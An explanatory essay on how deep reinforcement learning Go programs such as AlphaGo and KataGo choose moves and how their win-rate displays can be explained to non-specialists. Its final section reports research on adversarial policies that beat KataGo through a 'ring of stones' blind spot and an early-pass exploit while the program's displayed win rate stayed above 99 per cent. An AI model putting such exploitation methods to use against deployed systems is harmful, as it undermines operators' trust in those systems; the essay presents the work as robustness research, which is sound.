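# Explaining deep reinforcement learning systems such as AlphaGo to non-specialist decision makers

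## How a system like AlphaGo chooses, and what explaining it means

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo learned to play from records of human games and then through reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Its designers did not write down what makes a move good. The "deep" in "deep reinforcement learning" refers to neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on a great many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training.

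Researchers have applied the same family of methods to medical treatment, driving, traffic signals and fine-tuning language models. The people who must approve such a system, regulate it or act on its output often have no training in machine learning, though they may be leading experts in the field where it is used. In this sense, a Go professional reviewing a game, a doctor in intensive care and an official drafting rules are all non-specialist decision makers. Explainable reinforcement learning is research that tries to explain to people what a trained system does and why. Gajcin and Dusparic observe in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most methods in this research produce technical explanations for developers and experts.

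### A Go position in the terms of reinforcement learning

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Halfway through a game, it is AlphaGo's turn to move. AlphaGo is the agent, the trained system that observes a situation and chooses an action. The position on the board is the state, and placing a stone on a legal point is an action. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens. In AlphaGo it is 0 after every move except the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

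The agent learns a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A policy network gives a probability to each possible action. The agent also learns to estimate value, the future reward from the present state. In Go, this amounts to an estimated chance of winning. A value of 0 means an even game, and −0.8 means a 10 per cent chance. AlphaGo resigns when the value falls below −0.8.

Go has too many possible sequences of moves for a program to work through them all. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, against roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so the number of possible sequences is on the order of 250^150. A perfect player that could follow every sequence to the end would need neither a policy nor a value estimate. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used both to reduce the search. The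 policy narrows the moves the program examines, and the value estimate lets it stop looking ahead long before the game would end.

### Learning from people, then from self-play

The designers first trained a policy network to predict the move a human had chosen in each of about 30 million positions, taken from games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. The network receives the board as 48 grids of numbers, which mark features such as the colour of each stone and the free points next to its group. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best result from other research groups.

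Predicting what people play is a different aim from winning. The designers therefore copied the network and set the copy to play against earlier versions of itself, a procedure known as self-play. They then changed each weight ρ of the copy according to the rule

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network had given to its move a in position s, and z is the final result, +1 or −1. The derivative gives the direction in which a small change in the weight makes that move more probable. After a win the rule makes all of the winner's moves a little more probable in such positions, and after a loss it makes the loser's moves less so. One day of training covered 1.28 million games. The new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one trained on human moves. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without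 looking ahead at all.

The designers had this stronger network play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each game, and trained a second network on those positions. This value network takes a position and returns one number that predicts who will win.

### The search

During a game AlphaGo combines these parts in a tree search: it looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations. (The technical name of its version is Monte Carlo tree search.) Each simulation starts at the position on the board and runs down through a growing tree of moves and replies. For every move a in a position s the program stores the probability P(s, a) from the policy network, the number of visits N(s, a), meaning how many simulations have already passed through that move, and the action value Q(s, a), the average result of those simulations. At each step the simulation follows the move with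 the highest total of Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u is a bonus:

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. In the match against Fan Hui, c was 5. The bonus grows with the probability the policy gives a move and shrinks with each visit to that move.

For example, suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 10 / 80, or 0.31, and its total is 0.41. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 9 visits and an average result of 0.05, but its bonus is 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 10, or 0.50, which brings its total to 0.55. The next simulation follows B, even though the policy network gives A a higher probability and A has a better average result so far. If B then turns out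 badly, its average and its bonus both fall and the search returns to A. If B does well, it receives more visits.

AlphaGo scores a position at the edge of the search tree in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a much smaller and faster policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight, then updates the visit count and action value of every move on the path to that position. When the search time runs out, it plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues chose this over the move with the highest average because it is less sensitive to outliers. A move simulated only three times can have an excellent average by luck. If the most visited move is not the one with the highest average, AlphaGo searches for longer. The sequence of moves that the search examined most is the expected line of play, which specialists call the principal variation.

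The probabilities in the bonus come from the network that learned from human games, although the self-play network is the stronger player. AlphaGo performed better with the human-trained network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one, as Silver and colleagues suggest. P therefore estimates how likely a strong human would be to play a move. The search can still choose a move with a low P, as it did with move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol.

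*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, a later system that uses a single network for both move probabilities and value. AlphaZero learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves and the rules. The same method, with a separate network for each game, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

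### Why the system is opaque

AlphaGo is opaque even though its makers can print every weight, probability and visit count and rerun any position. The policy network alone has about 3.9 million weights, calculated from the published layer sizes. The 48 input grids have names and the output has an obvious meaning, but nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in between, so a Go player cannot look up an entry for "this group is in danger".

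Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, scored positions at the time of their first matches using features its programmers had defined, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. A chess player can break down such a score and see, for instance, that an exposed king accounts for most of it. But no one can read through all the positions Stockfish examined, which numbered about 70 million a second, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaZero.

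A game program can be hard to understand because of how it scores a single position or because of how many positions it scores. The second difficulty is less serious for AlphaGo, because its search tree records statistics that a person can read, including which moves the search visited, how often, and with what average result. These statistics directly determine the move. However, they are computed from many thousands of network outputs, and someone who asks why the value network gave one position 0.3 and another 0.1 will find only the network's calculations.

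### Why a move is harder to explain than a label

Most methods of explanation come from research on classifiers, programs that attach a label to an input, such as a bank's program that approves or refuses loans. The decision is complete in one step, and an explanation can point to something in the application, such as an income that would have led to approval if it had been higher. A move in Go, by contrast, earns no reward of its own, and its merit depends on perhaps a hundred further moves by both players.

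Training has to cope with the same delay. The single result at the end of a game is used to judge every move in it, blunders included, so good moves can be told from bad ones only by averaging over a great many games. Specialists call this the credit assignment problem. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) list it, along with delayed rewards, among the reasons so few papers on explanation had dealt with reinforcement learning. They add that the data points are not independent of one another. AlphaGo's designers had run into this problem when they trained the value network on complete human games. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share one outcome, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on one position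 from each of 30 million games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

Gajcin and Dusparic use a small grid world to show what a classifier-style explanation leaves out. An agent must pick up a key of any colour and take it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which occasionally brings a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent stepped to the right, a good answer could cite a past event (it had picked up the blue key) or a future goal (it is heading for the blue lock). If the step leads across ice, the answer may be a preference for speed over safety. A list of the current square's features gives none of these answers. In Go, the board shows nearly everything important about the past, so an explanation of a move has to deal mostly with the future.

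The future an agent expects cannot be recovered from its value estimate alone. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this with a fork in a road. An agent can take the upper or the lower branch and can collect a reward of 2 on either one. The starting point has a value of 2 in both cases, so one cannot tell from the value which branch the agent expects to take. Their theorem covers problems with more than one equally good policy and concerns what one can infer from values alone. A tree search like AlphaGo's separately stores the line of play it expects, so that part of its look-ahead is available. The theorem still applies to each value that the value network supplies at the edge of the tree.

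An agent that doesn't search ahead provides less material for an explanation. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that training usually produces a preference for some actions over others, with no record of how the preference arose. One remedy is to simulate what the trained agent would do next. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) do this for an agent that controls traffic lights. They sample its likely actions, simulate what follows each, and repeat, which produces a tree of probable futures that an operator can compare. The tree doesn't recover the outcomes that shaped the agent's estimates during training, and those outcomes can differ from the simulated ones if, for example, the agent was trained under different conditions from those in which it is used.

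Yau and colleagues capture the outcomes behind the estimates by keeping a running count, during training, of the future states that feed into each value. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train extra models alongside the policy to learn how each source of reward affects the agent in different states. People who saw the resulting explanations predicted the agent's next action better than people who saw other standard kinds of explanation. Both methods require the developer to collect this information while the agent learns, so the developer may have to train the agent again if a customer asks for it after delivery.

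### Post-hoc and readable, faithful and convincing

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished system's behaviour produced by a separate method. One example is a heat map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. The alternative is a readable policy, a decision tree or short program that makes the decisions itself and that a person can follow step by step. Advocates of readable policies argue that they need no separate explanation. Engineers often train a decision tree to imitate a network. If the tree then replaces the network, it is a readable policy. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it misleads wherever it disagrees with the network.

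An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision, whether or not people find it convincing. For example, a commentator might say that AlphaGo played a certain move to build a wall facing the left side of the board. Go players may find this persuasive, and it may even be a good reason to play the move, but the explanation is faithful only if something in the networks or the search corresponds to it.

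*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is. It gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows the program's real reasoning, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst possibility. The judge would have been better off with no explanation, which would at least have left some doubt.

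Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them measures plausibility, but *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that such user studies cannot establish faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers interfere with the system. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), they commonly remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance collapses, then remove what it marks as unimportant and check whether performance holds. This evidence is indirect, and different tests of this type rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness in language models as an open problem.

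### What a decision maker needs to have explained

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write that engineers handing over a system tend to deliver a ranking of influential variables and believe that they have been transparent. The recipients, however, want to know what would happen if they intervened, and whether the data are reliable under all the conditions in which they work.

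What they want also depends on the decision they face. A doctor with a patient, or an operator at a traffic console, has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. The explanation has to concern the case at hand and should help the person tell good advice from bad. An explanation that only raises confidence can do harm, because it encourages over-reliance, which is following a system's recommendation when it is wrong.

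The hospital's managers have to decide whether to use the system at all. They would learn little about the next thousand recommendations from even a perfect explanation of one. They need to know how the policy behaves across all the situations it will encounter, including rare ones, and where it fails.

Legislators and regulators have to decide what rules should govern the system. They share the managers' concerns, but also need to consider how the developer trained the system, what reward it was trained to pursue, how anyone could check the developer's account, and who is accountable for a bad outcome. Much of this information is not about the system's neural networks.

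Research on explanation offers something for each of these people, but much more for some than for others. Cheng and colleagues sort the methods by what they explain. Some identify the features of a situation that most influenced a single action, and others identify the decisive moments in a longer sequence of events. A third group makes the whole policy understandable, for example by expressing it as a set of rules. Methods in the last group try to identify which training experiences shaped the policy. They could help detect harmful training data, but they take a lot of computation, and one of the main techniques has performed poorly on language models.

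*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Strikingly few works explain sequences, although the technology's decisions only make sense in sequence. Saulières attributes this to the influence of research on classifiers. Of the 238 surveyed papers that fall fully within the field, 55 tested their method on users. The other 183 provide no evidence from user tests that an explanation would help a doctor, a manager or an official understand the system better.

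## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: win rates, candidate moves and expected lines

AlphaGo's search produces numbers that a Go player can read without training in machine learning. Silver and colleagues published such numbers for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, with AlphaGo to play as Black. They drew the board six times, with different information about the candidate moves each time.

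### One move against Fan Hui, drawn six times

The first board shows the value network's estimate of the percentage chance of winning after each move. This estimate is made without looking ahead any further, so a player can treat it as a first impression.

The second board shows the same network's estimates after the search. The number on each move is the average estimate for the positions that the simulations reached after that move. If a move scores well on the first board and worse on the second, the search has probably found good replies for the opponent.

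The third board also averages over the search, but it uses only the results of the quick games that AlphaGo plays out to the end. The weak policy that plays these games predicts the human move 24.2 per cent of the time, less than half as often as the main policy network, but it takes 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds. Each quick game gives a definite score between weak players, while the value network estimates how a game between much stronger players would end. AlphaGo performed best with an equal mixture of the two, which won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions with other settings. If the second and third boards differ, a player has a reason to look at the position again.

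The fourth board shows the policy network's predictions of what a strong human would play, which do not measure how good a move is. The fifth shows the share of simulations that went through each move, and AlphaGo plays the move with the largest share. The sixth shows the expected line as a numbered sequence of stones.

The professional player Fan Hui did not play the reply in AlphaGo's expected line, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own move. AlphaGo's makers chose this single position for publication, so it does not show how often a professional would prefer the expected reply to the one he played.

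The six boards are faithful because they show the quantities that the search used. But they do not give the kind of reason a Go teacher would, such as a weak group or a valuable area that accounts for the difference between two win rates. The expected line helps when it includes the benefit of a move, such as a capture at the end, but much less when the benefit builds gradually over the rest of the game.

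The percentages are also easy to misread. Because the value network learned from self-play games, an estimate of 60 per cent for Black means Black would win about 60 per cent of games between two players like the self-play network. Black's win rate might be quite different if two humans took over the same position.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. At move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he thought the move had been relayed wrongly. He later called it creative and unique. Another professional, An Younggil, described it as "a rare and intriguing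 shoulder hit". Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a news report from Seoul, explained the move to the general public by saying that the machine "knew the move wouldn't make sense to all those humans". AlphaGo had actually calculated a probability, which Fan Hui gives in a statement published by Google Arts & Culture as "a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting that move".

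This figure is the policy network's estimate of how likely a human would be to play the move. It doesn't show how likely AlphaGo was to play it, how good the move was, or whether an audience would understand it once they saw it. The figure also depends heavily on the games the network learned from. KataGo, a later and stronger program that learned from self-play, gives the same move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. KataGo also estimates that the move barely changed either side's chances of winning, and that Lee's reply was the best available.

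An example with invented numbers shows how the search can choose a move that the policy network rates so low. Move A is an ordinary move with a probability of 0.4, and move X is a strange one with a probability of 0.0001. After 10,000 simulations, A has 7,000 visits and an average result of 0.02, while X has no visits. With the constant c at 5, the search rule gives:

- for A, a bonus of 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 7,001, or 0.029, and a total of 0.049;
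- for X, a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.050.

If an unvisited move X is given an average of 0, and every other move has a lower total than X, the next simulation tries X.

Suppose that this simulation returns 0.20, a clearly better result than A's average. The bonus for X halves to 0.025, but its total is now 0.225, so the search goes back to it again and again. If later simulations confirm the result, X overtakes A after about 7,000 visits and AlphaGo plays it. Now suppose that the first simulation returns −0.10 instead. The total for X drops to −0.075, and more than 200,000 further simulations must pass before the bonus has grown enough for a second try. A low probability therefore doesn't rule a move out, but it delays the first look and makes an unlucky first result very costly. (The real program also rescales the human probabilities before it uses them, which the example ignores.)

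Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, also reasons from the published algorithm, arguing that move 37 must have had a very high action value to overcome its low probability. Bailey attributes that value to the value network, because the quick games follow a policy that imitates people, and concludes that AlphaGo must have learned the merit of such moves in self-play. On this account the move was not inevitable, because another training run might never have explored moves of that kind, and even the same trained program might not have sampled it during the search. The argument is plausible, but it relies on how the program works in general, not on the numbers from that game.

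Even with those numbers, we would know only that the search rated the move highly. The merit of move 37 depends on whether the resulting stones prove useful 50 or 100 moves later, because the move doesn't start a fight that a player could calculate to the end. An expected line of ten moves would be too short to show whether the stones become useful.

AlphaGo's makers had more success explaining another puzzling move from the same game, move 167, which looked to commentators like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. One of the makers explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. This explanation matches AlphaGo's training, in which every win earned the same reward of +1. Professionals could also use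 it to interpret AlphaGo's play, and An Younggil suggested reading its slack-looking moves as a declaration of victory. But the explanation describes a general tendency, so it cannot rule out that a particular slack move was simply a mistake.

### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth, on 13 March, commentators thought he was behind when he played move 78, wedging a white stone into the centre of the board. Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, called it a "divine move" and admitted he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and the estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

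If the commentators had seen the six boards at move 79, they would have seen a comfortable lead for AlphaGo. The display would have been faithful to AlphaGo's estimate, which was a 70 per cent chance of winning. But that estimate was wrong, so the display would have misled anyone who took it as a description of the game.

David Ormerod, who analysed the match for a Go website, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search spends little time on continuations that look unpromising, so it can miss an important one. He said this before any analysis of the program's calculations was available. In June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, told an audience at a Dutch university that his team had corrected the fault. The new version kept Black's advantage after move 78. Huang traced the problem to the policy network, which had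 failed to guide the search to the right continuation. As the invented example shows, a move with a very low probability may receive hardly any simulations.

Huang's account rests on better evidence than Ormerod's, since his team could change the program and run the position again. But the test covers only that position, so it is unclear how many others have the same problem. The bad moves after move 87 have a simpler possible explanation. AlphaGo's training treated all defeats alike, so once every continuation looked lost, nothing favoured a sensible move that would lose by less.

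### Explanations written afterwards

Fan Hui became an adviser to DeepMind after losing to AlphaGo and wrote commentaries on its games against Lee. The commentaries combine AlphaGo's win rates and expected lines with explanations in ordinary Go terms. In December 2017 DeepMind also released a teaching tool, AlphaGo Teach, which shows AlphaGo's win rates for moves in thousands of common opening sequences. Players have to work out for themselves why one move scores higher than another.

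*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes AlphaGo's style in words. Baker and Fan write that the program excels at using "influence", the effect of stones on the area around them, and gives it up freely when the opponent's influence can be reduced later. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players have a proverb that the second line brings only defeat, and these stones gained just 4 points of territory while making White stronger. According to Baker and Fan, AlphaGo made this trade to keep White's stones separated. It then wore down White's influence from the top and bottom and reached a winning position.

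They also discuss a new way to invade a corner early in the game, at the point three lines in from both edges. Players had long thought this invasion unsuitable for the opening because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, so it gained the territory and gave up only moderate influence. This left its corner slightly less secure, but it could finish the corner later.

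The game record shows that AlphaGo omitted the exchanges. Baker and Fan know Go well, but their claim that it did so to limit the opponent's influence is an interpretation. The value network returned higher numbers for these positions, but they offer no evidence that anything inside it corresponds to influence or to keeping stones apart. They point out that the network processes all the stones at once, but it also does this when AlphaGo plays badly, so this cannot explain why a particular move is good.

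Their broadest claim, that AlphaGo's strategy shows "a lack of preconceptions", describes how certain games looked to professionals but fits the program itself rather poorly. Later in the same notes they write that AlphaGo learned from human games and usually plays the corner sequences that modern players use. Its policy network also exists to supply expectations about which moves are worth examining.

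These explanations may still be good reasons for a person to play the moves. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, won a tournament game with another of the variations that Baker and Fan describe. He could have won with it even if their account did not match AlphaGo's calculations. Without a test, their commentary is a set of well-informed hypotheses. One could test it by changing the position so that White's stones were connected anyway, then checking whether the value network still scored the second-line moves above the alternatives.

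### Did professionals learn from the moves or from the displays?

Professional players may not use a program during a match, so if their moves improve, they have learned something. After March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's published games, which showed its moves but little else. On 25 October 2017 a developer released Leela Zero, a free program based on the methods of AlphaGo's successor. Players could enter any position and see several candidate moves, the win rate for each, and the expected line of play.

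Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence of events as a natural experiment. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020. For every move they asked Leela Zero for its own choice and calculated a gap:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the player's win rate as estimated by Leela Zero. If Leela Zero's own move would lead to a win rate of 55 per cent and the player's move leads to 52 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The mean gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the total.

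*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the work, checked the measure on the games of a 13-year-old professional who admitted cheating with a program in an online match. Her average gap was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her other 51 games.

The gap between the professionals and the program barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves and not later in the game, when positions are more complicated and rarely repeat. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's "reasoning processes" rather than from its actions alone.

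They support this with a comparison based on military service. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and those in the army had little access to the new programs. Players outside the army improved after Leela Zero's release, while those serving showed no clear improvement. But soldiers also had less time to study Go by any method, which could itself have held them back. They could also play in a tournament at most once a month, and fewer games make a real improvement harder to detect.

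Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how much 1,241 professionals from several countries improved. They analysed 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019, focusing on the first 30 moves of each game. Before strong programs became public, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent. The number of errors, defined as moves at least 10 points worse than the program's choice, fell by 33.7 per cent, and the largest single mistake in a game shrank by 21.9 per cent.

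Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela adopted methods similar to AlphaGo's. Shin and colleagues use a date eight months later. The difference matters because any improvement in those months would fall within the period when, in the Korean data, players had hardly improved. Choi and colleagues found a small effect at first, about 0.22 points in the first quarter, which grew by roughly 0.12 points a quarter. This growth is consistent with players adopting the tools gradually, but it also makes the improvement harder to attribute to one release.

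Several other comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Players under about 27, who were probably quicker to adopt them, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. Professionals did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than they were, so having a computer to practise against was apparently not enough. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clean control group and no record of how much each player used a program. Since older players used the programs too, the comparison between age groups probably understates the effect.

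The evidence suggests that the displays helped players more than the moves alone, but it does not isolate what in the displays helped. AlphaGo's published games were few, and players could not ask about the moves it had rejected. With Leela Zero, they could test thousands of their own ideas and get an immediate answer. Players therefore got the win rates, the expected lines and much more practice at the same time. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same program and the same number of positions, but show the win rates and expected lines to only one group.

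It is also debatable whether the displays contain reasoning at all. Shin and colleagues count win rates and expected lines as the program's reasoning, and in their 2020 version they take the result as evidence that explainability is important. Choi and colleagues write that AI "does not yet explain why a particular choice has better outcomes", although it does tell players whether a choice was good. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, describes his training similarly. He counts a move as an error if the win rate drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and as a critical mistake if it drops from 80 to 20. He adds that the old practice of replaying a game with other players to discuss mistakes has become "almost meaningless". He seems to be learning from very accurate grades rather than explanations, and supplying the reasons himself.

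Players may have only memorised the program's recommended moves, which would have given them little understanding. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. Move quality had been almost flat for 66 years and rose after 2016–17. The rise was similar when the researchers removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had followed a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

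Players' new moves also got better. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from all earlier recorded games. Before the programs arrived, these moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. Adding 600,000 moves from the program's games against itself to the historical record hardly changed the rise in novelty, so the players were not just copying sequences from the program.

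These tests make it unlikely that players relied only on memorisation, but they may have memorised some moves. A player who had memorised Leela Zero's favourite move, or KataGo's second choice, would still be counted as departing from KataGo's first choice. The 2023 study also treats 2016 and 2017 as a single turning point, so it cannot separate the effects of AlphaGo's moves from those of the later displays.

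All of these studies judge human moves by a program's win rates. They can show that professionals came to play more as the programs recommend. Because the programs are much stronger than any human, this is very probably an improvement. However, in a position like the one after move 78, a player who rightly disagreed with the program would receive a worse score.

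## KataGo: a confident display and a hidden weakness

KataGo is a free Go program that its creator, David Wu, published in 2019. It works much like AlphaZero. Professionals and amateurs use it to review their games. Its display, which is the same kind as Leela Zero's, shows what players usually want to know after a game, such as who was ahead, which move lost the lead, and what would have been better.

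Researchers rely on KataGo's judgement too. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses a test built on KataGo to measure how well AI models play Go, and the models' scores correlate at 0.92 with their ratings from games against one another.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone head start in each game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives him a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Another report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), explains that people find such a program hard to face because, when it leaves an unsettled group of stones alone, a human opponent can be almost certain it has a reply ready.

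That inference is usually sound. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a kind of group that KataGo leaves alone because its network misjudges it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second Go program, which they call an adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. To predict KataGo's replies during its search, it had to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice, but it did not need to see the network's weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

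The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had been trained to use. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move every time, but KataGo won only three of the games.

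The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary against this defended version. Without search, defended KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, and it lost all 1,048 games to the new adversary. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. KataGo without the passing rule still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

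The researchers estimate that training this adversary took just under 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version used 7.6 per cent and won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and reached a beginner's rank. It beats KataGo only because it leads the game into positions that KataGo misjudges.

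### The ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call these empty points liberties.

The adversary starts by placing a small block of stones in one quarter of the board, where it looks lost. KataGo surrounds the block with stones that eventually join into a ring. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring, often over more than a hundred moves. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could still save it by capturing the block inside or breaking through the wall, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the last liberty, removes the entire ring and wins.

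Wang and colleagues' Go expert judged that the saving moves would be trivial to find for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them too.

### What the win rate showed

In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 simulations per move. Its estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began building the inner block at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin until the adversary's move 189, after which the ring was lost.

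In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. By then it was usually too late to recover. In 25 lost games in which KataGo used ten million simulations, its last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss.

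A person watching only the display would have concluded that KataGo was winning easily and that nothing on the board needed attention. As with AlphaGo's estimate after move 78, the display correctly showed the win rate the program had calculated, but that estimate was wrong. Seeing the moves KataGo expected would probably not have revealed the danger either, because the win rate would already have fallen if the search had concentrated on the capture.

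Anyone who could also see the adversary's estimate would have had some warning, because it was less extreme and changed much more gradually. Giving KataGo more time also helps, up to a point. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations, it preferred a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

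### A weakness that people can understand

KataGo's display hid the weakness, but people found it fairly easy to understand once they saw the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the game records and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Shin Jin-seo, a far stronger player, needed a two-stone advantage of his own to win two out of three ordinary games.

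Other players have since used the ring against several other leading Go programs. The adversary was much less effective against other programs, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It had learned to predict KataGo's replies, and these programs reply differently. Pelrine, who had learned the general idea, used it to beat Leela Zero when the program was running 100,000 simulations per move.

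A comparison shows that the ring of stones triggers the error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) constructed a small-board position that Black is winning. A Go program they had trained gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program's estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. A Go player can understand this result without knowing about neural networks.

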